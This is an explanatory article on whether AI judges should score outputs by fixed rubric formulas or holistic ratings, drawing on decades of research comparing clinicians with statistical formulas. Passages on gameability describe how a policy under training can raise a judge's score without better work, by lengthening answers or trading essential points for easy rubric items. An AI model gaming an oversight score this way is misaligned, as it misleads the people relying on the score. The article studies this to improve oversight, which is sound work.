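# Mechanical Aggregation versus Holistic Model Judgment in AI Oversight

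## Two ways to turn evidence into a verdict

AI oversight is the checking of what an AI system produces or does, before anyone relies on it or during training. Other AI systems now do much of that checking. A language model that evaluates another system's output is called a judge, and it can produce a score in two ways. In a holistic verdict, the judge reads the output and gives one overall score, weighing internally whatever it noticed. In mechanical aggregation, the judge records separate findings and a rule fixed in advance combines them, so the same findings always give the same score. Researchers have compared formulas with the holistic judgment of human experts since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually matched or beaten the experts. Whether that result also holds for language models is a newer question, and it matters in practice because developers use judges' scores to train models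 as well as to evaluate them.

A medical question from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference. The paper released about 20,000 medical prompts with checklists for marking the answers. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer gives the full correction as 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts) but recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm.

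Suppose a medical assistant model gets the calculation right, explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit, warns about overcorrection, and then recommends 390 mEq, half the full amount. A judge that gives an overall rating from 1 to 10 might return an 8 because nearly everything in the answer is sound, or a 3 because the dose is more than twice the reference dose. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell how the judge assessed the dose.

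Under the other procedure, the judge works through the checklist, which for this question has seven entries, including the correct formula, the dose of about 150 mEq and the reason for a partial correction. The judge marks the dose as not met and the other six entries as met, and a scoring formula turns the marks into a score. The marks show that the answer lost points because of the dose. How many points it should have lost is a separate question, which the scoring formula settles before the judge reads the answer.

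### Collecting and combining

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* set the terms of the debate, distinguished the kind of information someone has from how they combine it. His critics tended to confuse the two. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) illustrates every combination. A psychologist can form an impression from a personality-test profile or put the same scores into an equation. A team can discuss a social worker's case history, or a parole board can look up the facts of that history in a table of past cases. A prediction based on test scores is therefore not necessarily mechanical, and a formula can include subjective impressions.

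In 1966 another psychologist, Jack Sawyer, shifted the emphasis from the kind of information to how someone collects it. Pederson (1974) reproduces his scheme in *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods*. Collection is mechanical when rules set in advance leave no room for judgment, as with a standard test, and clinical when it depends on judgment, as in an interview. The table below gives Sawyer's names for the four cells and an AI oversight counterpart for each. A cue is one separately recorded piece of evidence.

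| | Judgment combines the cues | A fixed rule combines the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment collects the cues | *Pure clinical.* An interviewer forms an overall impression. A judge reads an answer and returns a rating. | *Trait ratings.* Interviewers rate separate traits and an equation combines them. A judge marks a checklist and a formula adds up the marks. |
| A fixed procedure collects the cues | *Profile interpretation.* A psychologist interprets a sheet of test scores. A judge looks over the results of automatic software tests and returns a rating. | *Pure statistical.* An equation combines test scores. A program runs the software tests and reports the share passed. |

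Sawyer also had a third row, for predictions that draw on both kinds of collection, and allowed for intermediate cases.

Most proposals for mechanical aggregation in AI oversight occupy the upper right cell. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) introduces the subject with a familiar medical example, the Apgar score. Someone rates a newborn's heart rate, respiration, reflexes, muscle tone and colour at 0, 1 or 2 each, which takes a trained eye in the case of colour, and then simply adds up the five numbers. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a more demanding case, in which pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease along nine dimensions and a statistical formula combined the ratings. The structure is the same if a language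 model does the rating, so using a formula doesn't mean giving up the model's ability to read. If anything, language models widen the range of material that a formula can use. Meehl's comparison required machine-readable data, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) points out that far more data now qualifies because language models can process detailed health records.

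The two steps are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Dawes and Meehl's chapter discusses a "gestalt characteristic", an expert's impression of the whole that is recorded as if it were one more cue. This could be seen as an input or as a combination the expert has already made. The same problem arises with checklists for language models. One of the generic items that Gunjal and colleagues tried requires the answer to be "genuinely helpful" for the user's situation. A judge can hardly mark that item without first making a small holistic judgment, whereas an item such as "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" requires little judgment.

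Judgment also enters before anyone marks anything, and a formula removes it only from the last step. The psychologist Robert Holt, as Pederson reports, objected that clinical judgment plays a part in every stage of prediction, including choosing what to measure and what to predict. Judgment also went into the bicarbonate checklist, which a language model wrote from the reference answer. If the reference dose is wrong, the checklist is wrong too.

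### Three designs for a judge

Studies of language-model judges mostly compare three arrangements, and Gunjal and colleagues built all three. In the simplest, the rubric-free verdict, the judge sees a question and an answer and rates the answer from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). In the other two, the judge also receives a rubric, which is a list of statements about what a good answer contains. An answer either meets or fails each statement, called a rubric item.

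Under implicit aggregation the judge reads the whole rubric, with each item labelled by importance, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The prompt tells it to "consider all rubrics holistically", so the weighing stays inside the model. Under explicit aggregation the judge marks each item separately, and a weighted sum produces the score:

score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

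Here k is the number of items, m is 1 for an item that the answer meets and 0 for one it misses, and w is the item's weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores from a seven-item rubric can be compared with scores from a twenty-item one. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. "Pitfall" items, which cover common mistakes, have a weight of 0.9 and are worded so that an answer earns the credit by avoiding the mistake.

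With these weights, the bicarbonate rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total of 5.3. The answer that recommends 390 mEq misses one essential item and meets everything else, so it scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. It gets this score even though the question was about the dose and the dose is wrong by the rubric's standard.

The three designs differ in more than one respect, so comparisons among them need care. Going from a rubric-free verdict to implicit aggregation gives the judge a rubric but still leaves it to combine the evidence. Going from implicit to explicit aggregation keeps the rubric but uses a formula to combine the marks. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a judge that returns an overall rating sees the full answer and can react to a fault that no rubric item names, while the formula receives only the marks. Dawes and colleagues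 call this relation inclusion, meaning that one method's information is a subset of the other's, and they recommend giving both methods identical data wherever possible. Going straight from a rubric-free verdict to explicit aggregation both adds a rubric and changes how the evidence is combined, so any gain in accuracy may be due to the rubric rather than the formula.

### When the sum ranks the wrong answer first

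The bicarbonate example involved a single answer that scored too high. A weighted sum can also rank two answers in the wrong order, as a constructed example shows. The rubric in this example has nine items: one essential, two important and six optional.

| Items | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One essential | 1.0 | misses it | meets it |
| Two important | 0.7 each | meets one | meets both |
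| Six optional | 0.3 each | meets all six | meets none |
| Weight earned, out of 4.2 | | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Score | | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Answer A leaves out the essential point but still scores higher, because a sum lets easy items make up for a missed important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained on rubric scores, identifies this compensation as the weak point of such scores and fixes it by grouping items so that a group counts only when the answer meets every item in it.

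The weights in the example are the ones Gunjal and colleagues used, yet the outcome conflicts with what they meant by "essential". Their instructions for writing medical rubrics define an essential item as one whose absence makes the response "invalid". Under a weighted sum, a response that misses the essential item only loses a share of the points, in this case 1.0 out of 4.2, or 24 percent. If the essential weight is raised to 1.1, the two answers tie, and above that B leads. But if the rubric gains one more optional item that A meets and B misses, A leads again until the essential weight passes 1.4. Whatever fixed weight the essential item has, enough minor items will outweigh it.

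A rubric with six optional items out of nine is lopsided. In the medical set that Gunjal and colleagues released, 22 percent of items are optional, and a question has 7.5 items on average. An outright reversal like this one probably needs an unusual rubric or two unusual answers. But an answer that fails on the main point can score high without either, as the bicarbonate case showed.

A judge that returns an overall rating does not have to follow this arithmetic. It can mark an answer down to 2 for missing one essential point, or it can overlook the omission because the answer includes six pleasant extras. Gunjal and colleagues describe a trade-off in which fixed sums give more control and are easier to interpret but can be brittle.

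### Why a model's overall rating counts as holistic

On the older definitions, there is a real case against classing a language model's output with a clinician's impression. Grove and Meehl counted computer programs as mechanical as long as their predictions were "precisely reproducible". Recht treats "mechanical rule" as a synonym for "algorithm", a step-by-step process that a computer can carry out. A language model is such a process, and with random sampling switched off, it can in principle return the same rating for the same text every time.

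But with the simple formulas in the older studies, someone could also write down how much each cue counted, which isn't possible with a language model. The Apgar score, for example, is reproducible, and it also has a stated rule by which poor muscle tone lowers a baby's score by up to two points, regardless of the other signs. A language model produces a rating through billions of arithmetic operations, and no stated rule among them fixes how much a wrong dose lowers it, so two answers with the same faults in different words may receive different ratings. Mechanical aggregation prevents this, provided the judge has recorded the same findings for both answers.

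Writing out reasons for a rating, as clinicians also do, does not make a model's judgment mechanical. Meijer and colleagues state that even a well-substantiated judgment is holistic if the judge combined the evidence "in the mind", because the reasons do not commit the judge to weighing the next case in the same way.

This classification does not settle how much of the evidence on human experts applies to models. Meijer and colleagues write that people weight information inconsistently from one case to the next, and that they also weight it inaccurately. A language model with stable output may weight information more consistently than people do, but just as inaccurately. A formula's advantage over such a model could then be smaller than its advantage over human experts.

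### Four standards of comparison

Psychologists used accuracy as their standard, which is how closely the scores agree with an outcome (a later fact or a trusted label, such as a physician's assessment). AI oversight adds other standards, including transparency and gameability. Transparency is how well a person can trace a score to particular findings and dispute one of them. Gameability is how easily the party under evaluation can raise its score without doing better work. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of medical question answering, describes one easy way to do this. When a judge marks items only as met or not met, a longer answer can touch on more of them and earn more credit, even if some of the added material is unsupported.

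The fourth standard, robustness to optimization pressure, concerns how well a score still tracks quality after long training to raise it. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt and 300 rounds of adjustment. If a policy wrote answers A and B from the nine-item example, each round would make it slightly more likely to omit the essential point and include the six extras.

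## Human experts compared with formulas

### Burgess and the parole board

The Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess produced the earliest known comparison of experts with a formula as a member of a commission examining the Illinois parole system. The governor appointed the commission after inmates killed a deputy warden during a prison escape in 1926. Police searching the warden's office had found letters showing that he and other officials were selling parole for cash and political favours. Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount this history in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* and say that Burgess came to prediction almost by accident. He was not primarily a statistician and sat in on a colleague's class to brush up his skills.

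Burgess's method needed little statistics. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each fact 1 if parolees in the same category had broken parole less often than average and 0 otherwise, then added up the points. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

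Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into those likely to violate parole, those unlikely to, and uncertain cases. Recht gives the share of correct predictions:

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Tally, with ten points as the pass mark | 86% | 51% |

The tally did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also covered every man, while the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction undecided, so their percentages include only the cases they felt able to predict.

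Accounts of the study differ. Recht describes 1,000 men and two psychiatrists, while Grove and Meehl describe 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, and say the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success. Grove and Meehl also say that expert opinion decided which factors counted as favourable. In the usual description of Burgess's method, the points came from the violation rates of the same men. If so, Burgess tested the tally on the records he had used to build it, which gave it an advantage, though probably a slight one because there were so many cases and no fitted weights. Illinois continued to use the tool in parole decisions for decades.

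### Meehl's condition and the early studies

Meehl's 1954 book turned scattered results like this one into a general question and set rules for a fair comparison. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) gives two of them. The expert and the formula must have access to the same data, and researchers must test the formula on cases they didn't use to build it. Without the second rule, a formula can look accurate because its weights fit chance patterns in one sample.

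Many studies gave the expert more information than the formula. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had both numbers, as well as other test scores, a personality inventory, notes from a preliminary interview and an eight-page form on the student's background. They then interviewed the student themselves. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women but less accurate for men, for whom the equation accounted for 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades than the counselors did.

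A 1941 study by Wittman comes closer to a language model marking a checklist. Wittman used a scale of 30 cues to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The cues ranged from the duration of the illness to highly interpretive ones, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. She set the weights by judgment, based on earlier studies. The psychiatric staff gave their own prognosis at a conference before treatment began. The hit rates that Grove and Meehl reprint work out to about 81 percent for the scale and 45 percent for the staff, across 343 patients. The comparison may have favored the staff, since a meeting of the therapy staff later decided how each patient had turned out.

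The scale used the sort of impressions psychiatrists formed every day, but adding up those impressions worked far better than discussing the patient. The margin is unusually large, and later averages are much smaller.

By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and according to Grove and Meehl the formula equalled or beat the experts in every one. (Meehl had counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.) Meehl's book prompted many more studies over the following decades. Formulas were clearly better in around three fifths of them and roughly level with the experts in the rest.

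Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count ties in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. This argument may not hold for language models. A model that marks twenty rubric items one at a time may well cost more to run than one that returns a single holistic rating, in which case a tie would favour the holistic rating.

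### How large the average advantage is

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting human health and behaviour. The studies, published in English since the 1920s, made 617 separate comparisons on outcomes including medical diagnosis, parole violation and the bankruptcy of firms. Each study contributed its median difference between expert and formula, so a study with dozens of comparisons counted once. The researchers excluded studies in which the experts and the formula predicted different cases, and comparisons in which experts could decline to predict hard cases. Grove and Meehl had already described this design in 1996.

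They counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference reached 0.1 on a transformed scale. That is roughly the difference between being right 60 percent of the time and 50 percent, or between a correlation with the outcome of .57 and one of .50. (A correlation of 0 means that predictions and outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means that they line up perfectly.) By this standard, about 46 percent of the studies favoured formulas, 48 percent were near ties and 6 percent favoured clinicians. The split in the 1996 summary is almost the same, with 64 studies favouring formulas, 64 near ties and 8 favouring clinicians.

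Recht describes the threshold for a tie as roughly five percentage points, but in Grove and Meehl's own example it is ten. At ten points, a formula that was right 58 percent of the time would have tied with an expert who was right 50 percent of the time, so the near ties could include some useful advantages for either formulas or experts.

Grove and colleagues found that formulas were on average about 10 percent more accurate than human experts. Mellers and colleagues give an average of d = 0.12 for what appears to be the same survey, and call the advantage small but consistent. If d is a difference in standard deviations, as it usually is, 0.12 is very small. On the scale that Grove and Meehl describe, it would mean about 62 percent correct against 50, which fits the 10 percent figure better. On either scale, formulas have a modest average advantage, made up of many ties and a substantial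 minority of clear wins.

Experts with long experience did no better against the formula than novices, and years of professional training made no real difference. The kind of formula mattered somewhat more. Weighted sums with statistically fitted weights did best, and unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. After Grove and Meehl set aside one very large study, formulas in which one cue changes the effect of another had an advantage of only about two percentage points in hit rate. Conjunctive grouping of rubric items is a rule of this kind, so the older literature gives little reason to expect much extra accuracy from it. The case for such grouping has to rest on how policies respond to a score, which these studies did not examine.

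The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the extra information the clinicians had, which is plausible given how many more studies favoured formulas. But eight studies spread over many fields are too few to show whether clinicians really do outperform formulas in a particular field.

In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis, which focused on mental-health practitioners and statistical formulas. Recht reports that the formula did better in 52 percent of the 48 predictions, the clinician did better in 10 percent, and the two were comparable in 38 percent. The average gain in accuracy from using a formula was 13 percent, and it varied with the type of prediction, the setting and the amount of information available to each side.

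### Hiring and admissions

The clearest numbers come from selection for jobs and universities. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcome. As far as possible, the experts and the formula used the same cues, and the formula never had information that the experts lacked. The experts also knew the jobs and organisations.

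A regression formula takes its weights from past data, so it predicts that data better than it will predict new data. Kuncel and colleagues therefore corrected the formulas' correlations in two ways. The milder correction estimates how well the best weights for the whole population would predict. The stricter one estimates how well the weights from one sample would predict in a new sample.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula, milder correction | Formula, stricter correction | Experts |
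|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

For job performance, the improvement is more than 50 percent with the milder correction and a little over 40 percent with the stricter one. For advancement and for academic results other than grades, the stricter correction removes the formula's advantage but never puts the experts ahead. Both methods left most of the variation in job performance unexplained. The formula's correlation of .44 means that it accounted for about 19 percent of the variation, while the experts accounted for about 8 percent.

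Before any correction, the formula did better in 24 of the 25 individual samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings correlated .74 with later achievement and the formula correlated .54.

Eight of the comparisons are especially relevant to rubrics because the formula gave every component equal weight. Those weights weren't fitted to the data, just as they aren't when a developer sets rubric weights by hand, so the results needed no correction for fitting. The formula did better in all eight, by .07 to .17. Some of the eight share participants, and five come from unpublished work, but they suggest that the advantage of formulas in this field doesn't depend on fitting the weights to data.

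Researchers see later performance only for people who were selected. Kuncel and colleagues could not correct for this, and they argue that it probably makes the true gap between formulas and experts larger than the measured one. It could also make the true gap smaller. If an expert's rating decided who was selected, everyone in the sample has a fairly high rating, and ratings that barely differ can't correlate strongly with later performance. The formula's scores for the same people would vary more. It is unclear in how many of the 25 samples an expert's rating decided selection.

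### Doctors and diagnostic rules

The strongest contrary evidence comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies in which doctors and a statistical rule assessed the same patients for the same disease. Each rule had been derived from earlier data and was compared with the doctors in a different population. The studies contained 46 comparisons across 13 conditions, such as blood clots, broken ankles and streptococcal throat infections.

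The review compared doctors and rules on two measures that matter in an emergency department, rather than on overall accuracy. These were the share of patients declared free of the disease, who can then avoid further tests, and the share of those cleared patients who actually have it. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, doctors and rules missed similar proportions of cases, and in nine of those 36 the rule also spared more patients further testing. The rules missed fewer cases in two comparisons but raised more false alarms both times, so no rule did better than the doctors on both measures. In the other eight comparisons the rules missed more cases, and they raised fewer false alarms in only two of those.

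Two of the larger studies behind these counts compared doctors with formulas for detecting clots in the lungs. In a study of 7,940 patients, doctors caught 69 percent of the clots and a points system called the Wells score caught 68 percent, and both cleared almost the same share of patients. In the other, with 8,138 patients, a rule called PERC cleared only people who had none of its warning signs. PERC caught 96 percent of the clots, compared with 71 percent for the doctors, but it cleared only 24 percent of patients, while the doctors cleared 67 percent. PERC is far more cautious, and whether that makes it better depends on how much harm a missed clot does compared with an unnecessary scan.

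Sanders and colleagues conclude that most of the differences between doctors and rules probably reflect the thresholds each used for calling a patient ill. The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of formula. In a study of 607 patients, clearing those with a Wells score of 4 or below, rather than only those below 2, reduced the share of clots caught from 79 to 59 percent and raised the share of healthy patients correctly cleared from 57 to 78 percent. A weighted sum of rubric items also needs a pass mark when someone uses it to accept or reject an output, so two systems with identical weights but different pass marks can make very different mistakes.

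Flaws in the studies don't seem to explain why doctors did about as well as the rules here when other experts so often did worse. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts, but one common problem would have favored the rules, because researchers may have known a patient's true diagnosis when they worked out the rule's answer. Another possible explanation is that structured data collection helped the doctors. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, they gave their opinion as part of a study that used it, and they may have recorded the rule's own variables for each patient. That resembles implicit aggregation by a language model. If going through a checklist improves the holistic verdict that follows, the formula's usual advantage would shrink. The review was not designed to test this, and seeing the patient in person may also have helped the doctors.

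### Objections to the comparisons

In a majority of Grove's 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and in no study did the formula use more information than the clinicians had. Clinicians have long complained that the experiments deprived them of what they normally rely on, but this is wrong about most of the research. Sanders and colleagues add that earlier research had found statistical models superior even when clinicians gathered whatever data they preferred.

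Grove and Meehl also treat extra information as a bias that can only favour the clinician, which would make every loss to a formula stronger evidence for the formula. This is less certain. Meijer and colleagues point out that weak information, such as an unstructured interview, can dilute strong information when a person combines them intuitively. Sarbin's counselors might have predicted grades better without the eight-page form. Some of the formula's lead may therefore come from leaving out weak information, and an expert who saw only the strong predictors might close part of the gap. The corresponding experiment for language models would give the holistic judge only the marks on the rubric items.

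Another complaint is that the contest favours formulas by design. Recht, who accepts the evidence, calls it "a rigged game". Meehl's question applies only when there is a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Both sides are then judged by their average success. Recht argues that under these conditions, a rule that maximises past success is by definition close to the best possible answer.

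Defenders reply that nobody has a better way to compare two forecasters. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often a recommended operation succeeds. The physician replies that the percentages are irrelevant because every patient is unique, an answer no sensible patient would accept. Meehl allowed that a clinician might spot the rare fact that overturns a prediction, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home, but insisted that the clinician's success rate with such insights could be measured like any other.

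The reply is convincing for questions like parole, where an event eventually settles who was right. It is less convincing elsewhere, and Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Mellers and colleagues describe geopolitical forecasting as a field poorly suited to formulas. An analyst predicting the spillover from the Syrian civil war has one such war to study, a few earlier ones that differ in important ways, and outcomes on which observers still disagree. Many outputs that an AI judge reviews are more like this forecast than like a parole decision. A later event shows whether a piece of code ran, but often no such event shows whether an explanation was good.

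Even in geopolitics, formulas were useful for combining human judgments. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments with hundreds of questions for five university groups. The winning group had no statistical model for most of the questions, so it collected probability estimates from volunteers and combined them with a formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records. It also trained the volunteers and put the best of them in teams, so the formula explains only part of its success.

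Practitioners also doubt that a formula built in one clinic will work in another. Grove and Meehl reply that if a formula is 20 percent more accurate than clinicians in several studies and loses 10 percent in a new clinic, it is still more accurate. They add that clinics can check a borrowed formula by counting its hits and misses, and that clinicians trained elsewhere also bring habits that may not fit the new patients. But their argument depends on a large initial lead, and many leads were small. In the selection studies, correcting for a move to a new sample from the same population erased two of five leads. The medical rules were all tested on new populations, and they rarely had a lead.

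### When people can overrule the formula

The most common response to this evidence is to use both methods. Grove and Meehl dismiss this because a dean can't both admit and reject an applicant when the equation and the committee disagree. In practice, a person usually makes the final decision. A survey from the 1980s that Kuncel and colleagues cite found that 2 percent of psychologists who assessed job candidates used purely mechanical methods, while nearly half mixed the two.

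In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendation but could hire against it. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average. The economists judged a hire by how long the person stayed, which is only part of what a manager might care about. Managers also chose when to make exceptions, so the result is about how often they overruled the test and doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. Still, if managers had mostly used their discretion to act on information the test missed, those who overruled it more often should have made better hires.

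This agrees with Meijer and colleagues' summary of the wider literature, which says that making exceptions to a rule tends to make predictions worse. They also report that professionals find it very hard to apply a rule without adding to it or adjusting the result.

How a human opinion is added to a formula seems to matter. Meijer and colleagues describe a job candidate who scores 4, 5, 3 and 3 on four measures, for a total of 15. One option is to rate an interviewer's overall impression on the same five-point scale and add it as a fifth score, so an impression of 3 brings the total to 18. This caps the interviewer's influence, and accuracy suffers only if the impression has a large weight. The other option is to let the interviewer see the total and change it, for instance by adding two points for a skill that nobody had planned to assess. Meijer and colleagues hypothesize that this option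 would be more popular but less accurate.

Some evidence suggests that human judgment can add value as an input. Mellers and colleagues describe a model that predicted the results of clinical trials, including those of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, by statistically combining forecasters' probability estimates with other inputs. It did better than the statistical model alone. The forecasters evidently knew something that the data did not contain, and the formula could use it without giving any of them a veto.

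### People who were not working on their scores

Almost none of the people in these studies were trying to raise their scores. Burgess's parolees could not change their age or their offence, and he computed their scores from records. Wittman's patients were not preparing for her scale, and a patient with chest pain has no reason to aim for a low Wells score. When a cue predicted the outcome in such data, it did so because of what people were already like, and they had not tried to look better on it.

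Job applicants are a partial exception, since they try to make a good impression in interviews and on personality questionnaires. Formulas therefore outperformed experts in hiring studies despite some ordinary self-presentation. But the experts saw the same polished answers, and the applicants had no way to learn the weights and try again. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that applicant pools may shift once the workings of a selection system become public. Some of them had earlier found that law school applicants who knew their chances of acceptance generally avoided schools for which they were under- or overqualified. These applicants changed only where they applied, but that made the pools at different schools very different.

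Recht notes that statistical prediction depends on the belief that the future will be like the past. The studies comparing experts with formulas could largely take this for granted, but training a policy against a score undermines it, because the policy's answers change in response to the score.

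## Mathematical explanations of the formula's advantage

A formula could beat an expert because it weights the cues better or because it applies the same weights to every case. Most comparison studies report only which was more accurate, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. In 1964, psychologists worked out an equation that can be used to distinguish them.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgment as looking at the world through a lens made of cues. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, illustrate his model with a study of pathologists and Hodgkin's disease. A pathologist can't observe how long a patient will live but can see nine features of a biopsy slide. Those features are related both to the patient's survival and to the pathologist's judgment. The judgment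 is accurate to the extent that the two relations match.

Researchers measure the match by fitting two regressions to the same cases. One predicts the outcomes from the cues, and the other predicts the expert's judgments from the cues. The lens model equation then splits the expert's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
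- Re is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. No other weighted sum can do better on those cases.
- Rs is consistency, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is 1 when the expert's relative weights are the best ones for predicting the outcome.
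- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert departs from their usual weights in the right direction, perhaps after noticing a relevant fact that isn't among the cues or a telling combination of cues.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of judgments, however the expert reached them.

Suppose Re and Rs are both 0.7, G is 0.9, and C is 0, so the second term is zero. The expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.44. A regression that predicts the expert's judgments uses the expert's own weights but never departs from them, so Rs becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. A formula fitted to the outcomes would reach 0.70. Inconsistency therefore accounts for 0.19 of the expert's 0.26 shortfall, and poor weights account for the other 0.07.

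The linear model gains by discarding everything the expert does outside the weighted sum, and some of that may be valuable. In this example the two square roots multiply to 0.51, so the expert's accuracy is 0.44 + 0.51·C. It passes 0.63 once C exceeds about 0.37. The more consistent the expert, the less outside knowledge it takes:

| Consistency (Rs) | Expert's accuracy with C = 0 | Linear model of the expert | C at which the expert draws level |
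|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. C averaged only .05, although they assumed it was zero in the many experiments that reported no value. People's judgments correlated .55 with the outcomes on average, and linear models of the same people correlated .64. G averaged .88 in tasks with two or three cues and .71 in tasks with more. People's weights therefore fit the task less well when there are more than three cues, and rubrics usually have more than three items.

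Rs measures how closely a weighted sum of the cues can reproduce an expert's judgments, not how repeatable those judgments are. An expert who always gives the same judgment for the same case can still have an Rs well below 1 if they combine the cues in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce. Both this kind of departure and random noise lower Rs, and only C shows whether the departure was useful. The distinction matters for language models, which can be perfectly repeatable without behaving like a weighted sum.

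### Replacing experts with models of themselves

In psychology, bootstrapping means replacing an expert with a linear model of that expert; the term has an unrelated meaning in statistics. Building such a model requires the cues and the expert's past judgments, but no outcomes. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, about how corn judges reached their ratings. In one study Dawes reviews, psychology students at Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten cues, and the linear model of each psychology student was more accurate than that student.

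Later results are more modest. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies with 52 judgment tasks, excluding any in which people learned how accurate they had been. The studies included 1,110 linear models, 532 of experts and 578 of novices. On average, a model's correlation with the outcome was .07 higher than that of the person it modeled. The gain was .12 for novices and only .03 for experts. The confidence interval for experts ran from −.07 to .10, so their models may have been no more accurate than they were.

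The lens model equation helps explain why experts gained less. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices. Putting each group's averages into the equation gives the linear models a lead of about .02 over experts and .13 over novices, close to what Kaufmann and Wittmann found. With the novices' C, the experts would have trailed by about .07. This check is rough, because the equation need not hold exactly when its terms are averaged separately, and the two collections probably share some studies. But it suggests that experts know things that a linear model of them leaves out, and that this knowledge usually improves accuracy slightly less than the model's consistency does.

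Bootstrapping failed more often than the averages suggest. Kaufmann and Wittmann write that 42 of the 52 tasks had a positive result, but the values they list task by task show 35 above zero, six at zero and 11 below. The worst failures came from a 1963 study in which people estimated IQ from summaries of inkblot tests. Clinicians beat their own models by .17 and .14, and students beat theirs by .19. According to the equation, people with sensible weights can beat their own models only if C is positive, so these judges may have noticed patterns that a weighted sum misses. They may also have been lucky, since each person judged only 30 cases with 10 cues. Models lost by smaller margins when managers predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed (−.08), students forecast sales (−.07) and polygraph interpreters judged who was lying (−.06).

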